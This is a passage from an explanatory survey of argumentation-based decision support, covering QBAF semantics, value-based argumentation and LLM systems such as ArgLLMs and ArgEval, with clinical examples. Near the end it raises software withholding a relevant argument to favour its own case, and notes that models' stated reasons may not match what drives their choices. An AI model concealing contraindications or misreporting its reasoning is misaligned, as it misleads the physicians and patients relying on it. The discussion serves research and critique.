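Some contraindications are meant as vetoes. If a drug would probably kill a patient, how well it treats the condition doesn't matter. Dung's framework can express this because an unanswered attack defeats its target regardless of the arguments in the target's favor. In a QBAF, supporters can outweigh the attack. Even with *kidneys* at 0.9 and attacking *prescribe* directly, *prescribe* ends above 0.5 under both semantics.

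Raising the contraindication to 1 only partly helps. In *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, Rago, Čyras and Toni study a version of DF-QuAD in which every base score is 0.5. They show that an argument has a strength of 0 only if its attackers total 1 and its supporters total 0. Any support therefore leaves the option with some strength, 0.46 in the physician's case. That is below the threshold but looks more like mild doubt than a prohibition.

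Under DF-QuAD, a direct attack of strength 1 prevents an option from rising above its base score, since the supporters' total cannot exceed 1. This works as a veto if the base score is 0.5 and the clinic accepts only options above 0.5. But if the software had given *prescribe* a base score of 0.7 because doctors usually choose the drug, the option would end at 0.64 and the man would get the drug.

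DF-QuAD can reproduce Dung's verdict when nothing supports the option and every base score is 1. In the original example, *faulty test* then has a strength of 1, *kidneys* 0 and *prescribe* 1. Quadratic energy gives the same arguments strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.8. Alfano and colleagues find it counterintuitive that a single attacker at full strength reduces an argument from 1 to 0 under DF-QuAD, and they prefer 0.5. A reduction to 0.5 may suit a debate about jobs, where even the best objection leaves something to discuss, but it does not suit a case where two drugs interact lethally.

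Munro and colleagues offer a way to build the difference into the semantics. They object that the common formulas subtract one side from the other and so treat attack and support symmetrically. Their alternative summarises attackers and supporters separately, using rules that can differ, and then combines the two results with the base score. They tried about five hundred such semantics on a single example to show how widely the results can vary. A clinic could choose a final rule that gives an option a score of 0 whenever one of its attackers has full strength. It would be simpler to check for vetoes first, remove the options they rule out, and use the QBAF to compare the rest. The physician can still dispute a veto, for instance because the test was faulty, but nobody can outweigh it by adding reasons in favour of the drug.

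### The properties a semantics should have

Since different formulas give different results, researchers have tried to identify the properties any reasonable formula must have. Baroni and colleagues collected 29 such properties from earlier work and showed that two general principles, in stricter or looser versions, imply all of them.

*Monotonicity* means that an argument's final strength should not rise when the argument gains an attacker, loses a supporter or has its base score lowered. Without this property, the software could recommend a drug more strongly after the physician added a contraindication. *Strict* monotonicity requires the strength to fall, unless it is already at the limit.

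Under *balance*, an argument should keep its base score if its attackers and supporters are equally strong. It should not end above that score if the attackers are stronger, or below it if the supporters are stronger.

*Robustness* means that small changes in the evidence or scores should not cause large changes in the outcome. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) applies this to rankings, such as a list of treatments from strongest to weakest.

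The table shows what researchers have established about the two semantics in the physician's case. It also includes open-mindedness, the requirement that enough evidence can bring any argument's strength as close as one likes to 0 or 1.

| Property | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Yes | Yes |
| Strict monotonicity | No | Yes |
| Balance | Yes | Yes |
| Open-mindedness | No | Yes |
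| Robustness of rankings | Not known | Not known |

*Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) lists DF-QuAD as monotonic, while Alfano and colleagues mark it as failing monotonicity, probably because they use the strict version. Munro and colleagues explain the distinction between the two versions. DF-QuAD fails the strict one because a single attacker at full strength brings the attackers' total to 1, after which further attackers add nothing. This seems right for vetoes, since a second lethal interaction does not make a drug any more forbidden.

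The failure of open-mindedness is more worrying. If *the drug works* had a strength of 1, the supporters' total would be 1 and no number of direct contraindications could bring *prescribe* below its base score. Whoever sets the scores should therefore be very reluctant to give any supporter a score of 1.

Quadratic energy has a weakness that none of these properties rules out. It uses only the difference between the two sides, so when every argument is at full strength, two attackers against no supporters have the same effect as 1,002 attackers against 1,000 supporters. Alfano and colleagues think the second dispute is nearly even and should leave the argument close to its base score, so they propose semantics that divide by the amount of argument on both sides. This makes sense for opinions in a debate, but not for every kind of argument. Two unanswered contraindications are just as dangerous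 when the patient's record also contains many considerations that cancel out.

Monotonicity and balance also leave much undecided. Baroni and colleagues count side A as at least as strong as side B only if each argument in B can be paired with a different argument in A that is at least as strong. When *kidneys* attacks *prescribe* directly, *prescribe* has one attacker at 0.9 and two supporters at 0.6 and 0.8. The attacker cannot be paired with both supporters, and neither supporter is as strong as the attacker, so neither side counts as stronger. Balance therefore does not determine whether *prescribe* should end above or below 0.5, and someone still has to decide whether one strong objection should outweigh two weaker reasons.

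These semantics may also fail to produce an answer when arguments attack each other in a circle. Suppose that *prescribe* and *wait* attack each other and both have a base score of 1. Applying the DF-QuAD formula to both at once changes both scores to 0, applying it again changes them back to 1, and they keep alternating. Most applications therefore ban circles, so they cannot directly represent the standoff for which Dung needed two semantics. They can instead score each option in a separate framework and compare the results, as Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) do for brain tumour treatments in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*.

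Yin and colleagues report that several widely used semantics satisfy monotonicity and balance, but that it is unclear whether any guarantees robust rankings. In their example, a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, scores 0.31, while antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, so a tiny change to one score could put either of them first.

The same can happen with a threshold. Under DF-QuAD, raising the score of the directly attacking contraindication from 0.9 to 0.93 lowers *prescribe* only from 0.51 to 0.495 but reverses the recommendation. No continuous formula can prevent this, because any threshold has strengths just above and just below it. But the software could show the physician how far each score would have to move to change the result, so she would know that the man's prescription depended on the difference between 0.9 and 0.93.

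## Arguing about what to do: goals, values and critical questions

The frameworks described so far treat an argument for "his kidneys are failing" and an argument for "he should have the drug" as the same kind of argument, although the first is about what to believe and the second is about what to do.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, explain the difference between questions of fact and decisions using the philosopher John Searle's idea of direction of fit. A belief has to fit the world, and because there is only one actual world, a question of fact has one right answer. When people make a decision, they try to make the world fit what they want. Many futures are possible, and people with different values can reasonably prefer different ones.

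*Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) uses the familiar argument about taxes as an example. One side wants higher taxes to promote equality, and the other wants lower taxes to promote enterprise. Both accept that each policy would work as intended and that equality and enterprise are both good. They disagree only about which matters more, so further evidence about the effects of taxes would not settle their disagreement.

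### Walton's scheme

Aristotle tried to present reasoning about action as deduction. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, show why this is difficult, using an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. A man has to be in London at 4:15 and the 2:30 train would get him there on time, so he decides to catch it. He could accept both premises and still not catch the train. There might be another way to get there, he might prefer to do something that the journey rules out, or the journey might have some other bad consequence.

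Douglas Walton, a philosopher who studied argument, therefore treated such reasoning as presumptive. In his scheme, if G is one of a person's goals and doing A is enough to achieve it, then the person ought to do A, unless someone raises a good objection. Walton attached four critical questions for finding objections:

- Are there other ways to achieve G?
- Is it possible to do A?
- Does the person have other goals to consider?
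- Would A have other consequences that matter?

These questions make criticism more systematic. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing what AI agents commit themselves to, points out that "the cross-examination comes pre-written" once an evaluator has identified the scheme.

### Adding circumstances and values

Atkinson and colleagues think that "goal" is ambiguous in Walton's scheme. Suppose someone in Liverpool wants to catch a train to London to say goodbye to a friend who is moving to Australia. If the goal is to reach London, the alternative is to drive there. If it is to see the friend, the two could meet at Heathrow Airport. If it is to honour the friendship, a telephone call might be enough.

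Their own scheme separates these meanings. Applied to the man with atrial fibrillation, it has five parts:

- *Circumstances (R):* he has an irregular heartbeat and a healed ulcer.
- *Action (A):* prescribe the anticoagulant.
- *New circumstances (S):* his blood clots less easily.
- *Goal (G):* he does not have a stroke.
- *Value (V):* his independence, which a stroke could take away.

Atkinson and colleagues list sixteen critical questions, which challenge different parts of the argument. These are five that the physician could ask:

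| What it challenges | Question about the prescription |
|---|---|
| Facts | Has the ulcer really healed, or has he bled again? |
| Effects | Will this dose make his blood clot less easily? |
| Alternatives | Could he avoid a stroke by having a procedure to close off the pouch in the heart where most of these clots form? |
| Side effects | Could the drug cause a bleed that puts him in danger? |
| Values | Is independence something he cares about, or has the physician assumed it? |

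Atkinson and Bench-Capon mention a seventeenth question, added later, about whether other people's actions could change the outcome. For example, the man might stop taking his tablets.

The question about facts would have exposed the second bleed, which the software missed, but only if the physician had looked for the answer. A list of questions doesn't give her time to look.

### Deciding how to settle each disagreement

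Atkinson and colleagues also sort their sixteen questions by what would settle them. Four concern what is true, so the parties can investigate or ask an expert. Seven, including most questions about alternatives and side effects, concern what is best, and the answers depend on preferences. The other five concern representation, meaning whether the parties use the same terms and logic. Atkinson and colleagues recommend settling facts and representation before discussing preferences.

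They classify whether a value is worth promoting as a question of representation. This makes sense for two computer programs with different lists of values. But if the man's daughter denies that saving money is a reason to withhold treatment, she understands the claim and disagrees about what should count as a reason.

For questions about what is best, they suggest finding out who has authority. In government, advisers are usually the authorities on facts and ministers on values. In the clinic, the physician would similarly be the authority on what the drug does, and the man on how much his independence is worth.

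They built two programs around the scheme. In one, two people took turns making moves such as denying the circumstances or the consequences. Users had to know the theory to choose the right move, and an uncooperative player could keep the discussion from progressing. The other, an online forum called PARMENIDES, led members of the public through the case for a policy and let them disagree at particular points. It was easier to use, and the answers showed whether someone who opposed a policy doubted the facts, expected it to fail, or rejected its aims.

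### Attacks that depend on the audience

After the parties settle the facts, their arguments may still conflict because they promote different values. Bench-Capon's value-based framework extends Dung's with a set of values, a label for the value each argument promotes, and one or more audiences. An audience is a ranking of the values. An attack defeats its target unless the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's. If both arguments promote the same value, the attack succeeds.

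Suppose the physician has another patient, a woman with advanced cancer, and there are two arguments about her treatment:

- *Chemotherapy:* she should have it because it would probably give her three more months. This promotes length of life.
- *Comfort care:* she should have treatment only for her symptoms because chemotherapy would make her sick for much of the time she has left. This promotes comfort.

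She cannot do both, so each argument attacks the other. Dung's framework would show that she could defend either choice, but would give her no reason to prefer one. Her ranking of the values decides between them:

| Her ranking | Attack on *chemotherapy* | Attack on *comfort care* | Accepted argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life above comfort | Fails | Succeeds | *Chemotherapy* |
| Comfort above length of life | Succeeds | Fails | *Comfort care* |

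The decision changes if the patient ranks comfort first, even though the prognosis and side effects stay the same. She can still believe that chemotherapy would give her three more months.

Bench-Capon treats fact as a special value that every audience must rank first, because otherwise people could reject facts they disliked. If a test showed that the patient's tumour resisted chemotherapy, the result would defeat *chemotherapy* under both rankings, and *comfort care* would be acceptable under both. Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if every audience should accept it, and *subjectively acceptable* if only some should.

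An argument can also be objectively acceptable when no fact settles the dispute. In an example from legal philosophy, Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out. The argument that he may take it promotes life. One objection, based on property, is that taking it violates Carla's rights. A reply, also based on property, is that her rights are intact if he pays her. But another argument based on life is that Hal need not pay, because nobody should die because they are too poor to pay.

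If life ranks above property, the argument from poverty defeats the demand for payment. The objection about Carla's rights then stands, but it cannot defeat an argument based on life. If property ranks above life, the demand for payment stands and defeats the objection. Hal may therefore take the insulin under either ranking, but he has to pay only if property ranks higher. Two people who rank the values differently could agree about the insulin and argue only about the payment.

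### What a ranking leaves out

The framework compares only the labels on the arguments, so it treats three extra months of life the same as three extra years. The woman might refuse chemotherapy for three months and accept it for three years, but no single ranking of life and comfort can represent that. The framework also lets each argument promote only one value, whereas comfort care might let her stay at home as well as avoid sickness. *Preference-based argumentation: Arguments supporting multiple values* extends the framework so that one argument can promote several values.

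A complete ranking of values always produces a single set of accepted arguments, as long as no arguments with the same value attack each other in a circle. This is convenient for software, but it gives a woman who barely prefers comfort the same answer as one who is certain. Markovich and van der Torre instead formalise an ethical theory in which weighing the reasons can leave several options permissible, which would suit her better if she were torn.

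### Facts that remove a conflict of values

Atkinson and colleagues apply the framework to a patient at risk of blood clots. Three software agents, Jay, Kay and El, have different information about him. Kay assumes his blood is not prone to clotting and proposes doing nothing, to save money. Jay has evidence that it is, and proposes aspirin. Kay objects that he has a history of gastritis, so aspirin could cause an ulcer. Jay then suggests clopidogrel, which also prevents clotting but is expensive. The choice now depends on whether safety ranks above cost.

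El then reports that a drug to protect his stomach is available. This answers the objection to aspirin, and the agents no longer have to rank safety against cost. Either ranking leads to aspirin, given that El has authority over the choice of drug and prefers aspirin to clopidogrel.

However, this result depends on how Kay stated the first proposal. Doing nothing costs little even if the patient's blood is prone to clotting, so Kay's argument did not need the false assumption. If Kay had left it out, Jay's evidence would not have defeated the argument, and an audience that ranked cost above safety would have left the patient untreated. An argument that is acceptable under every ranking may stop being acceptable under every ranking when someone adds or rewords another argument.

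### Settling the arguments and then comparing the options

In a value-based framework, one successful attack eliminates an option. Since every treatment has drawbacks, a physician may prefer to ask which option has the better case overall. Amgoud and Prade (2006), in *Explaining Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty by Argumentation*, compare options this way. They object to methods that reduce a decision to a single formula, because the user then cannot see why one option is better than another.

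*Using arguments for making and explaining decisions* (2009) sets out their general method in two steps:

1. Build arguments about the facts and about the options, and use a semantics such as Dung's to work out which ones stand.
2. Compare the options in pairs, using the arguments that still stand.

The order matters because decisions depend on knowledge. *A unified setting for inference and decision* (2012) explains that the facts accepted in the first step can support the arguments for a decision. If the physician learns that a test was faulty, any objection to chemotherapy based on that test drops out before she compares the treatments.

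The second step needs a rule for comparing options. Suppose the woman most wants to live until her granddaughter's wedding, and cares somewhat less about avoiding sickness and staying at home. After the first step, chemotherapy has one strong argument in its favour, and comfort care has two weaker ones. A rule that compares the strongest arguments favours chemotherapy, but a rule that counts arguments favours comfort care. Other rules use only the arguments against each option, use the arguments on both sides, or merge all the arguments about an option into one. A pessimistic rule gives more weight to how badly an option might turn out, and an optimistic rule gives more weight to how well it might turn out.

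If someone else chose the rule, the woman can therefore state her priorities correctly and still get a recommendation she would reject. Amgoud and Prade's method lets her find out where this happened. *Using arguments for making decisions* also separates knowledge and its degree of certainty from the user's goals and their priorities. This lets the physician correct the medical knowledge and the woman change her priorities independently.

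### Who should rank the values

Atkinson and Bench-Capon show how much the ranking can matter with a debate about reducing road deaths in the UK. The government can install speed cameras, educate drivers or do nothing. Cameras intrude on privacy, which counts against freedom, and education costs money. Assume that drivers would slow down and that this would save lives. The framework then gives these results:

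| Ranking, highest first | Policy |
|---|---|
| Budget, life, freedom | Install cameras |
| Budget, freedom, life | Do nothing |
| Freedom, life, budget | Educate drivers |

(For education, the chapter gives a ranking with budget above life, but under its own rule the objection about cost would then defeat education.)

Who should rank the values depends on the purpose of the discussion. Atkinson and Bench-Capon say that when one person tries to persuade another, the ranking that counts is that of the person being persuaded. To get the woman to accept a treatment, the physician needs arguments that appeal to the woman's values. When people deliberate together, none of them can impose a ranking, so they have to find one they can all accept.

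Simple voting may fail to produce a group's ranking of values. Suppose three relatives are deciding for an unconscious patient and rank length of life, comfort and being at home differently. Two of the three could prefer life to comfort, two could prefer comfort to home, and two could prefer home to life. The majority preferences would then form a circle, and the framework would have no ranking to use. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) studies how groups might combine their views.

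Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) propose in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* that people set the strategy and the "value axioms" while an AI agent connects claims to evidence. In their medical example, the physician controls how much weight the evidence gets. That is reasonable for judging whether a trial applies to the patient, but she has the better claim to rank comfort against length of life because she is the one who will be sick or die sooner.

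People can rank values badly. A manager could put cost above patients' lives, and the framework would apply that ranking as consistently as any other. None of the seventeen critical questions challenges the ranking itself, but Atkinson and Bench-Capon refer to later work on dialogues in which people argue about the ranking before arguing about the action.

### When the software ranks them silently

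Atkinson and colleagues point out that designers who give an agent a fixed way of choosing between goals take responsibility for limiting what it can consider. Suppose the hospital's software ranks length of life first and displays only "chemotherapy recommended". The physician could check the prognosis and the test results and find them correct. She might then take the recommendation for a medical finding and never ask the woman about comfort. If the software learned its ranking from past cases, the value judgement may also belong to nobody, as Zeiser warned.

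Software could guard against this by running the framework under every ranking. If the recommendation never changes, the physician doesn't need to ask the woman to rank anything. If it does change, the software could show which values are responsible so that she can choose between them. Testing every ranking is practical when there are few values. Three values have six possible rankings and five have 120, but ten have more than 3.6 million.

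Asking only at the start may not be enough. Searle argued that people usually work out their preferences during practical reasoning, not before it. The woman might rank length of life first on a form, then change her mind when she learns that she would spend most of the extra time in hospital. The software should therefore let her revise the ranking after she has seen what follows from it.

The same freedom would let a physician adjust the ranking until the software recommended what she already wanted, much as participants in the experiment on teachers' contracts followed the scores more readily when the scores matched a prejudice. If the software kept the original and adjusted rankings and the reason for the change, a colleague could at least ask whether the change came from the patient or the physician.

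## Systems in which people and language models build and contest arguments

The examples so far assume that someone has already written the arguments, drawn the attacks and chosen the scores. For a long time, experts had to do this by hand, which limited the problems that argumentation software could handle. Language models can now write the arguments from ordinary text, but some may be bad, so researchers have built systems that let people find and correct them.

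### A shared design

Vasileiou and colleagues propose an architecture in which a language model writes arguments and marks which ones attack or support others, and a separate program computes the verdict using a fixed semantics. Each argument points to its source passage so that a reader can check whether the model made it up. When a person changes a score or adds an argument, the program recalculates the strength of every argument the change affects.

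In the clinic, the model would read the man's record and a guideline on anticoagulants. If the physician noticed that it had missed the second bleed, she would add the bleed as an argument against the drug and see the new result at once. She could make the same objection to an ordinary chatbot, but its reply might not take the bleed into account.

Recalculation may not give the result she expects. In an example from Vasileiou and colleagues, a physician enters a contraindication as an attack on the argument that the drug works. The same placement left *prescribe* strong in the kidney example.

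### Argumentative LLMs

Freedman and colleagues built an early system of this kind, Argumentative LLMs (ArgLLMs), and tested it on models from 2023 and 2024. It judges whether a claim is true in three steps:

1. The model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it, or answers "N/A" if it has no convincing argument. A deeper version repeats this for each of the two arguments.
2. The model rates how compelling each argument is, which gives the base scores. The claim itself gets either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be true.
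3. DF-QuAD combines the scores, and the system accepts the claim if its final strength is above 0.5.

One claim was that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model scored the supporting argument 0.85 and the attacking argument 0.70, and the claim's final score was 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, the claim must have started at about 0.71, so the two arguments together added about 0.04. Most of the final score came from the model's initial score, for which it gave no reasons.

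The main tests used 500 claims each, half of them true. These are the results for two OpenAI models, using the version with one argument on each side:

| Claims about | Model | Asked directly | Chain of thought | ArgLLM, model scores the claim | ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | GPT-4o mini | 78% | 79% | 81% | 74% |
| Questions needing several steps | GPT-4o mini | 77% | 75% | 74% | 66% |
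| Medical exam problems | GPT-4o mini | 74% | 72% | 71% | 62% |
| Medical exam problems | GPT-4o | 85% | 85% | 83% | 74% |

In a chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. ArgLLMs came close to this method's accuracy when the model also scored the claim. Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 percentage points in the version that is easiest to explain, where the claim started at 0.5 so that only the arguments could decide the verdict.

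The problem persists with newer models. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* tested ArgLLMs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on six collections of debates. The tasks included predicting whether the petitioner would win a US Supreme Court case. ArgLLMs were right 66% of the time with one level of arguments and 65% with two, while the same model was right 74% when asked directly. A likely reason is that ArgLLMs write one new argument for each side even when the transcript already contains many. A version that wrote arguments from each speaker's point of view, and took its starting score from a separate model, reached 78%. That separate model reached 77% on its own, so the arguments added little accuracy.

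A stronger argument for ArgLLMs is that people can correct them. In one example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument with a base score of 0.9. A user who spotted the fallacy in that argument lowered its score to 0.5, and the verdict changed to true. Freedman and colleagues prove that, under DF-QuAD, such edits never move the claim's score in the wrong direction, however deep in the framework the user makes them. An edit can still have no effect, because DF-QuAD is not strictly monotonic. Quadratic energy is strictly monotonic, so a user who wants every correction to have an effect has a reason to prefer it.

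### ArgEval and the brain tumour test

ArgLLMs write new arguments for every claim and handle only true-or-false questions. Dejl and colleagues designed ArgEval to choose among several options and reuse its arguments across cases. They tested it on choosing treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

ArgEval first identifies the treatment options. A language model extracted 179 treatments from the relevant pages of four clinical guidelines and recorded which passages mentioned each one. The researchers kept the nine that were specific, were not combinations of other treatments, and appeared in at least three of the guidelines. These nine included surgery, two doses of radiotherapy and the chemotherapy drug temozolomide.

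The model then built a general framework for each treatment, with arguments for and against it, base scores, and the conditions under which each argument applies. For example, one argument against surgery applies if the tumour involves a part of the brain that controls an essential function, or if the patient scores below 50 on the Karnofsky scale, which measures how well someone manages daily life.

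For each patient, the model only extracts facts such as age and Karnofsky score from the case description. A program removes every argument whose conditions the patient does not meet, along with any arguments that depend on it, and DF-QuAD scores the remaining arguments. Two patients can therefore get different recommendations from the same general framework, and a doctor can see which arguments caused the difference.

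The test had 360 written cases, which covered every combination of four ages, three results of a genetic test on the tumour, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations and two sexes. An oncologist helped write rules that labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended for each patient, giving 3,240 labels. A score matched "recommended" from 0.5 to 1, "maybe" from 0.25 to 0.75, and "not recommended" from 0 to 0.5. The table shows the share of labels matched with two language models:

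| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| ArgLLMs adapted to several options, best of four variants | 0.868 | 0.862 |
| ArgEval, best of eight variants | 0.849 | 0.882 |
| ArgEval, worst of eight variants | 0.443 | 0.628 |

The best of ArgEval's sixteen attempts on the same cases beat the better plain model by about 14 labels out of 3,240. With gpt-oss-20b, no variant beat the plain model. These results support Dejl and colleagues' description of ArgEval as competitive, but they don't show that it is more accurate.

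The large gap between variants matters more to a hospital. The variants that let the model give each treatment its own base score did worst, probably because a treatment that is good in general can be wrong for a particular patient. ArgLLMs, by contrast, did better when the model scored the claim, so a hospital could not safely carry over a setting that had worked in another system.

The match rate is also easy to score well on. If the ranges include their endpoints, a score of exactly 0.5 matches all three labels, so a program that gave every treatment 0.5 would have a perfect match rate. Dejl and colleagues also measured how well each method ranked the treatments, which a program that scored them all the same could not do well. On ranking, the best variant scored 0.977 out of 1, and the plain models scored 0.958 and 0.953.

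ArgEval takes less computation to run because it builds its frameworks once. Even its wordiest variant generated less than half as much text as the less wordy plain model. But no clinician used it to treat patients, and Dejl and colleagues leave studies with users to future work. The labels came from rules rather than real patients' outcomes, so the test measures how well ArgEval follows standard practice, not whether using it would help patients live longer.

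### Correcting one case or every later case

Dejl and colleagues distinguish local contestation, which corrects the result for one case, from global contestation, which can also improve the results for other cases. If the physician adds the second bleed to the man's framework, she corrects only his recommendation. She may also improve recommendations for later patients by changing the instructions for finding bleeds in doctors' notes.

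To demonstrate global contestation, the researchers took an ArgEval variant with a middling match rate of 0.801 and examined its output for one elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The variant correctly recommended the lower dose of radiotherapy, but it ranked two unsuitable options, the higher dose and surgery, above temozolomide. For the higher dose, the framework contained the right objections, but the arguments in favour outweighed them, so the researchers raised the objections' scores slightly and lowered the other scores. For surgery, the model had not classified a tumour in the thalamus as meeting the conditions for the objections, so the researchers clarified the descriptions of two of the facts it had to extract.

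These changes corrected the patient's result and raised the match rate across all 360 cases to 0.878, a gain of about 250 labels. This is good evidence that correcting one case can improve others, though the test made a large gain easier. The thalamus was one of only three tumour locations, so a third of the cases had the same problem. The researchers also knew the correct labels when they made the changes, whereas a doctor who disagrees with a recommendation may be wrong.

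A mistake in a global edit carries over to later cases. Suppose one of the physician's patients has a stroke after she withheld the anticoagulant, and she lowers the score of the bleeding objection in the general framework. Every later patient with an old ulcer is then more likely to get the drug. Yin and colleagues recognise that users may enter misleading evidence, deliberately or not, and suggest limiting who can contribute and giving more weight to trusted sources. A hospital could also rerun past cases with the proposed change and have a second doctor review every recommendation that changes. Local edits need fewer safeguards, and a physician treating a patient shouldn't have to wait for a committee to approve one.

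### Evidence without a recommendation

ArgLLMs and ArgEval still produce a verdict or a score for each option, which the physician may simply accept. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes Evaluative AI, which gives people evidence for and against the options they are considering and doesn't necessarily recommend one. Miller compares two friends: Bluster, who always tells you what to do and then defends that advice, and Prudence, who asks what you have in mind and points out its strengths and weaknesses. At one of his talks, all but three of more than 100 people preferred Prudence, though the names suggest which friend to prefer.

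Miller's main example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three likely ones. If the doctor asks about basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool shows that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then ask the same about melanoma. An ordinary explanation would justify the tool's own answer and give her little help with any other.

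Miller bases the design on research into how experts decide. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best performers chose a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it. Evaluative AI suits this approach because the doctor can start with her own hypothesis and ask what is wrong with it.

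Miller recommends it for important decisions where the person is accountable and has time to explore. He accepts that it will probably take more mental effort than a recommendation, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. It also leaves the tool some control over the decision, because a doctor may never ask about a diagnosis that the tool has filtered out. Miller also says it does not help people work out what matters to those affected, so the woman choosing between chemotherapy and comfort care would still have to rank her values.

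*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) used a method called weight of evidence to calculate how much each piece of evidence counts. The method compares how likely an observation would be if a hypothesis were true with how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applied it to images of skin lesions.

Yin and colleagues, who include Miller, instead represent the problem as a QBAF in which the hypotheses and the evidence are all arguments, and each attack or support has a weight. In their medical example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, and diagnoses support or attack treatments. A diagnosis such as viral pneumonia is therefore both a hypothesis about the symptoms and evidence about the treatment. A doctor who doubts the diagnosis can change its score and see how the scores of antiviral drugs change.

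The semantics then ranks the hypotheses. Besides the properties described earlier, Yin and colleagues want hypotheses with identical evidence to rank equally. A hypothesis should also rank at least as high as another that has the same evidence against it and less in its favour. They present the ranking as the system's preferences and not as a decision, but a busy physician may treat the top item as a recommendation. Miller had suggested showing a set of likely options, perhaps without their probabilities, to stop people fixing on one. A clinic could combine the two approaches by using the QBAF to select the options, listing them alphabetically and showing their strengths only on request.

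### Taking turns

The physician has her own reasons and weights, many of which she has never written down, but letting her edit the software's framework assumes that there is only one framework. In *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023), each party keeps a private QBAF, and the parties take turns building a shared framework that contains arguments, attacks and supports but no scores. When one party adds an argument, the other learns it and decides how much weight to give it.

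Their worked example uses letters for the arguments, but its numbers can describe a disagreement over the man's anticoagulant. A strength above 0.5 means that a party favours the drug. At the start, the software opposes it and the physician favours it. The table shows both of the physician's possible replies on her second turn.

| What the parties add to the shared framework | Software's strength for *prescribe* | Physician's strength for *prescribe* |
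|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Software: he could bleed. Physician: it would lower his risk of a stroke | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Software: he bled last year, so a bleed is more likely | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Physician's first option: the ulcer has healed | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Physician's second option: his age makes a stroke more likely | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The opening arguments change nothing because both parties already knew them. The physician gives last year's bleed a base score of only 0.2, so she still favours the drug. If she had given it 1, her strength for *prescribe* would have fallen to 0.43 and she would have agreed with the software.

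Her reply about the ulcer is stronger than the argument about age, with a base score of 0.6 against 0.5. But only the argument about age changes the software's position, because it strengthens a reason that the software had underrated, so the most effective argument depends on the other party's existing views.

Such an exchange needs rules:

- *Who speaks.* A turn-making function determines who may contribute at each step. In the experiments, the machine went first and the parties alternated.
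- *What they may add or challenge.* Every contribution has to connect to the question at issue. Nobody can repeat a contribution or withdraw one. Rago and colleagues also assume that the parties are truthful, and that if both know two arguments, they agree on whether one attacks or supports the other.
- *When to stop.* The exchange ends when the parties take the same position, or when everyone declines to add anything.

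The assumption about attacks leaves out disagreements over what an argument attacks, such as whether the kidney result attacks *the drug works* or *prescribe*. The physician needs to be able to dispute this. The ban on withdrawals also means that if she learns a laboratory result came from another patient's file, she can attack it but cannot remove it. The stopping rule doesn't determine what happens to the patient when the parties still disagree. Vasileiou and colleagues list how to resolve disagreements among the things such systems still need to define. For an AI-assisted decision, the simplest answer is that the physician decides and the record keeps both positions.

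Rago and colleagues tested different strategies in simulations without human participants, running 1,000 exchanges for each setting. The simulated humans discounted new arguments to imitate confirmation bias. When the machine gave no weight to new arguments, 19% of exchanges ended in agreement. When it gave every new argument a base score of 0.5, 42% did, and at the maximum of 1, 56% did. However, the machine's original position prevailed in only 20% of the agreements at the maximum score, compared with 79% when it gave new arguments no weight.

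A machine that accepts every argument it is given will therefore often agree with the physician, but this doesn't help when she is wrong. Agreement is a poor measure of success unless someone also checks which party was right. In the simulations, neither party could be right because the arguments were random.

Choosing each argument by its expected effect on the result led to agreement more often than choosing the strongest argument (48% against 42%). This is useful if it leads the software to raise points the physician has overlooked. But the truthfulness rule also allows the software to withhold a relevant argument because it might weaken the software's case, which would be worrying. A better rule for a medical system would require the software to disclose every serious contraindication, whichever side it helps.

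### What "faithful by construction" covers

An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that actually produced the output. Dejl and colleagues describe explanations drawn from QBAFs as "faithful by construction", and Freedman and colleagues compare them to decision trees, whose rules both produce and explain their answers. The claim is correct for the step from framework to verdict, because only the arguments, scores and formula affect the verdict, and anyone who has them can work it out by hand. A chain of thought may not be faithful, because a model can write down one line of reasoning and reach its answer another way.

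The claim doesn't cover how the model chose the arguments and scores. If the model misses the man's second bleed, the recommendation is dangerous even though the framework explains it faithfully.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether language models can identify what drives their own choices. Eight model configurations chose between pairs of options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how reliably patients take them. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the choices, and it correctly predicted 80% of new ones. In 61% of cases, the attribute that seemed to drive the choice was also the one the language model named as most important. Asking the language model to score each attribute separately, as ArgLLMs do with arguments, gave the same figure.

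This is well above chance, since there were four attributes. The models almost never named an irrelevant one, such as the symmetry of the packaging. The true figure could be higher, because the statistical model only estimates what drove a choice and was wrong about a fifth of the choices. Even so, the scores are an unreliable guide to what drove the models' choices.

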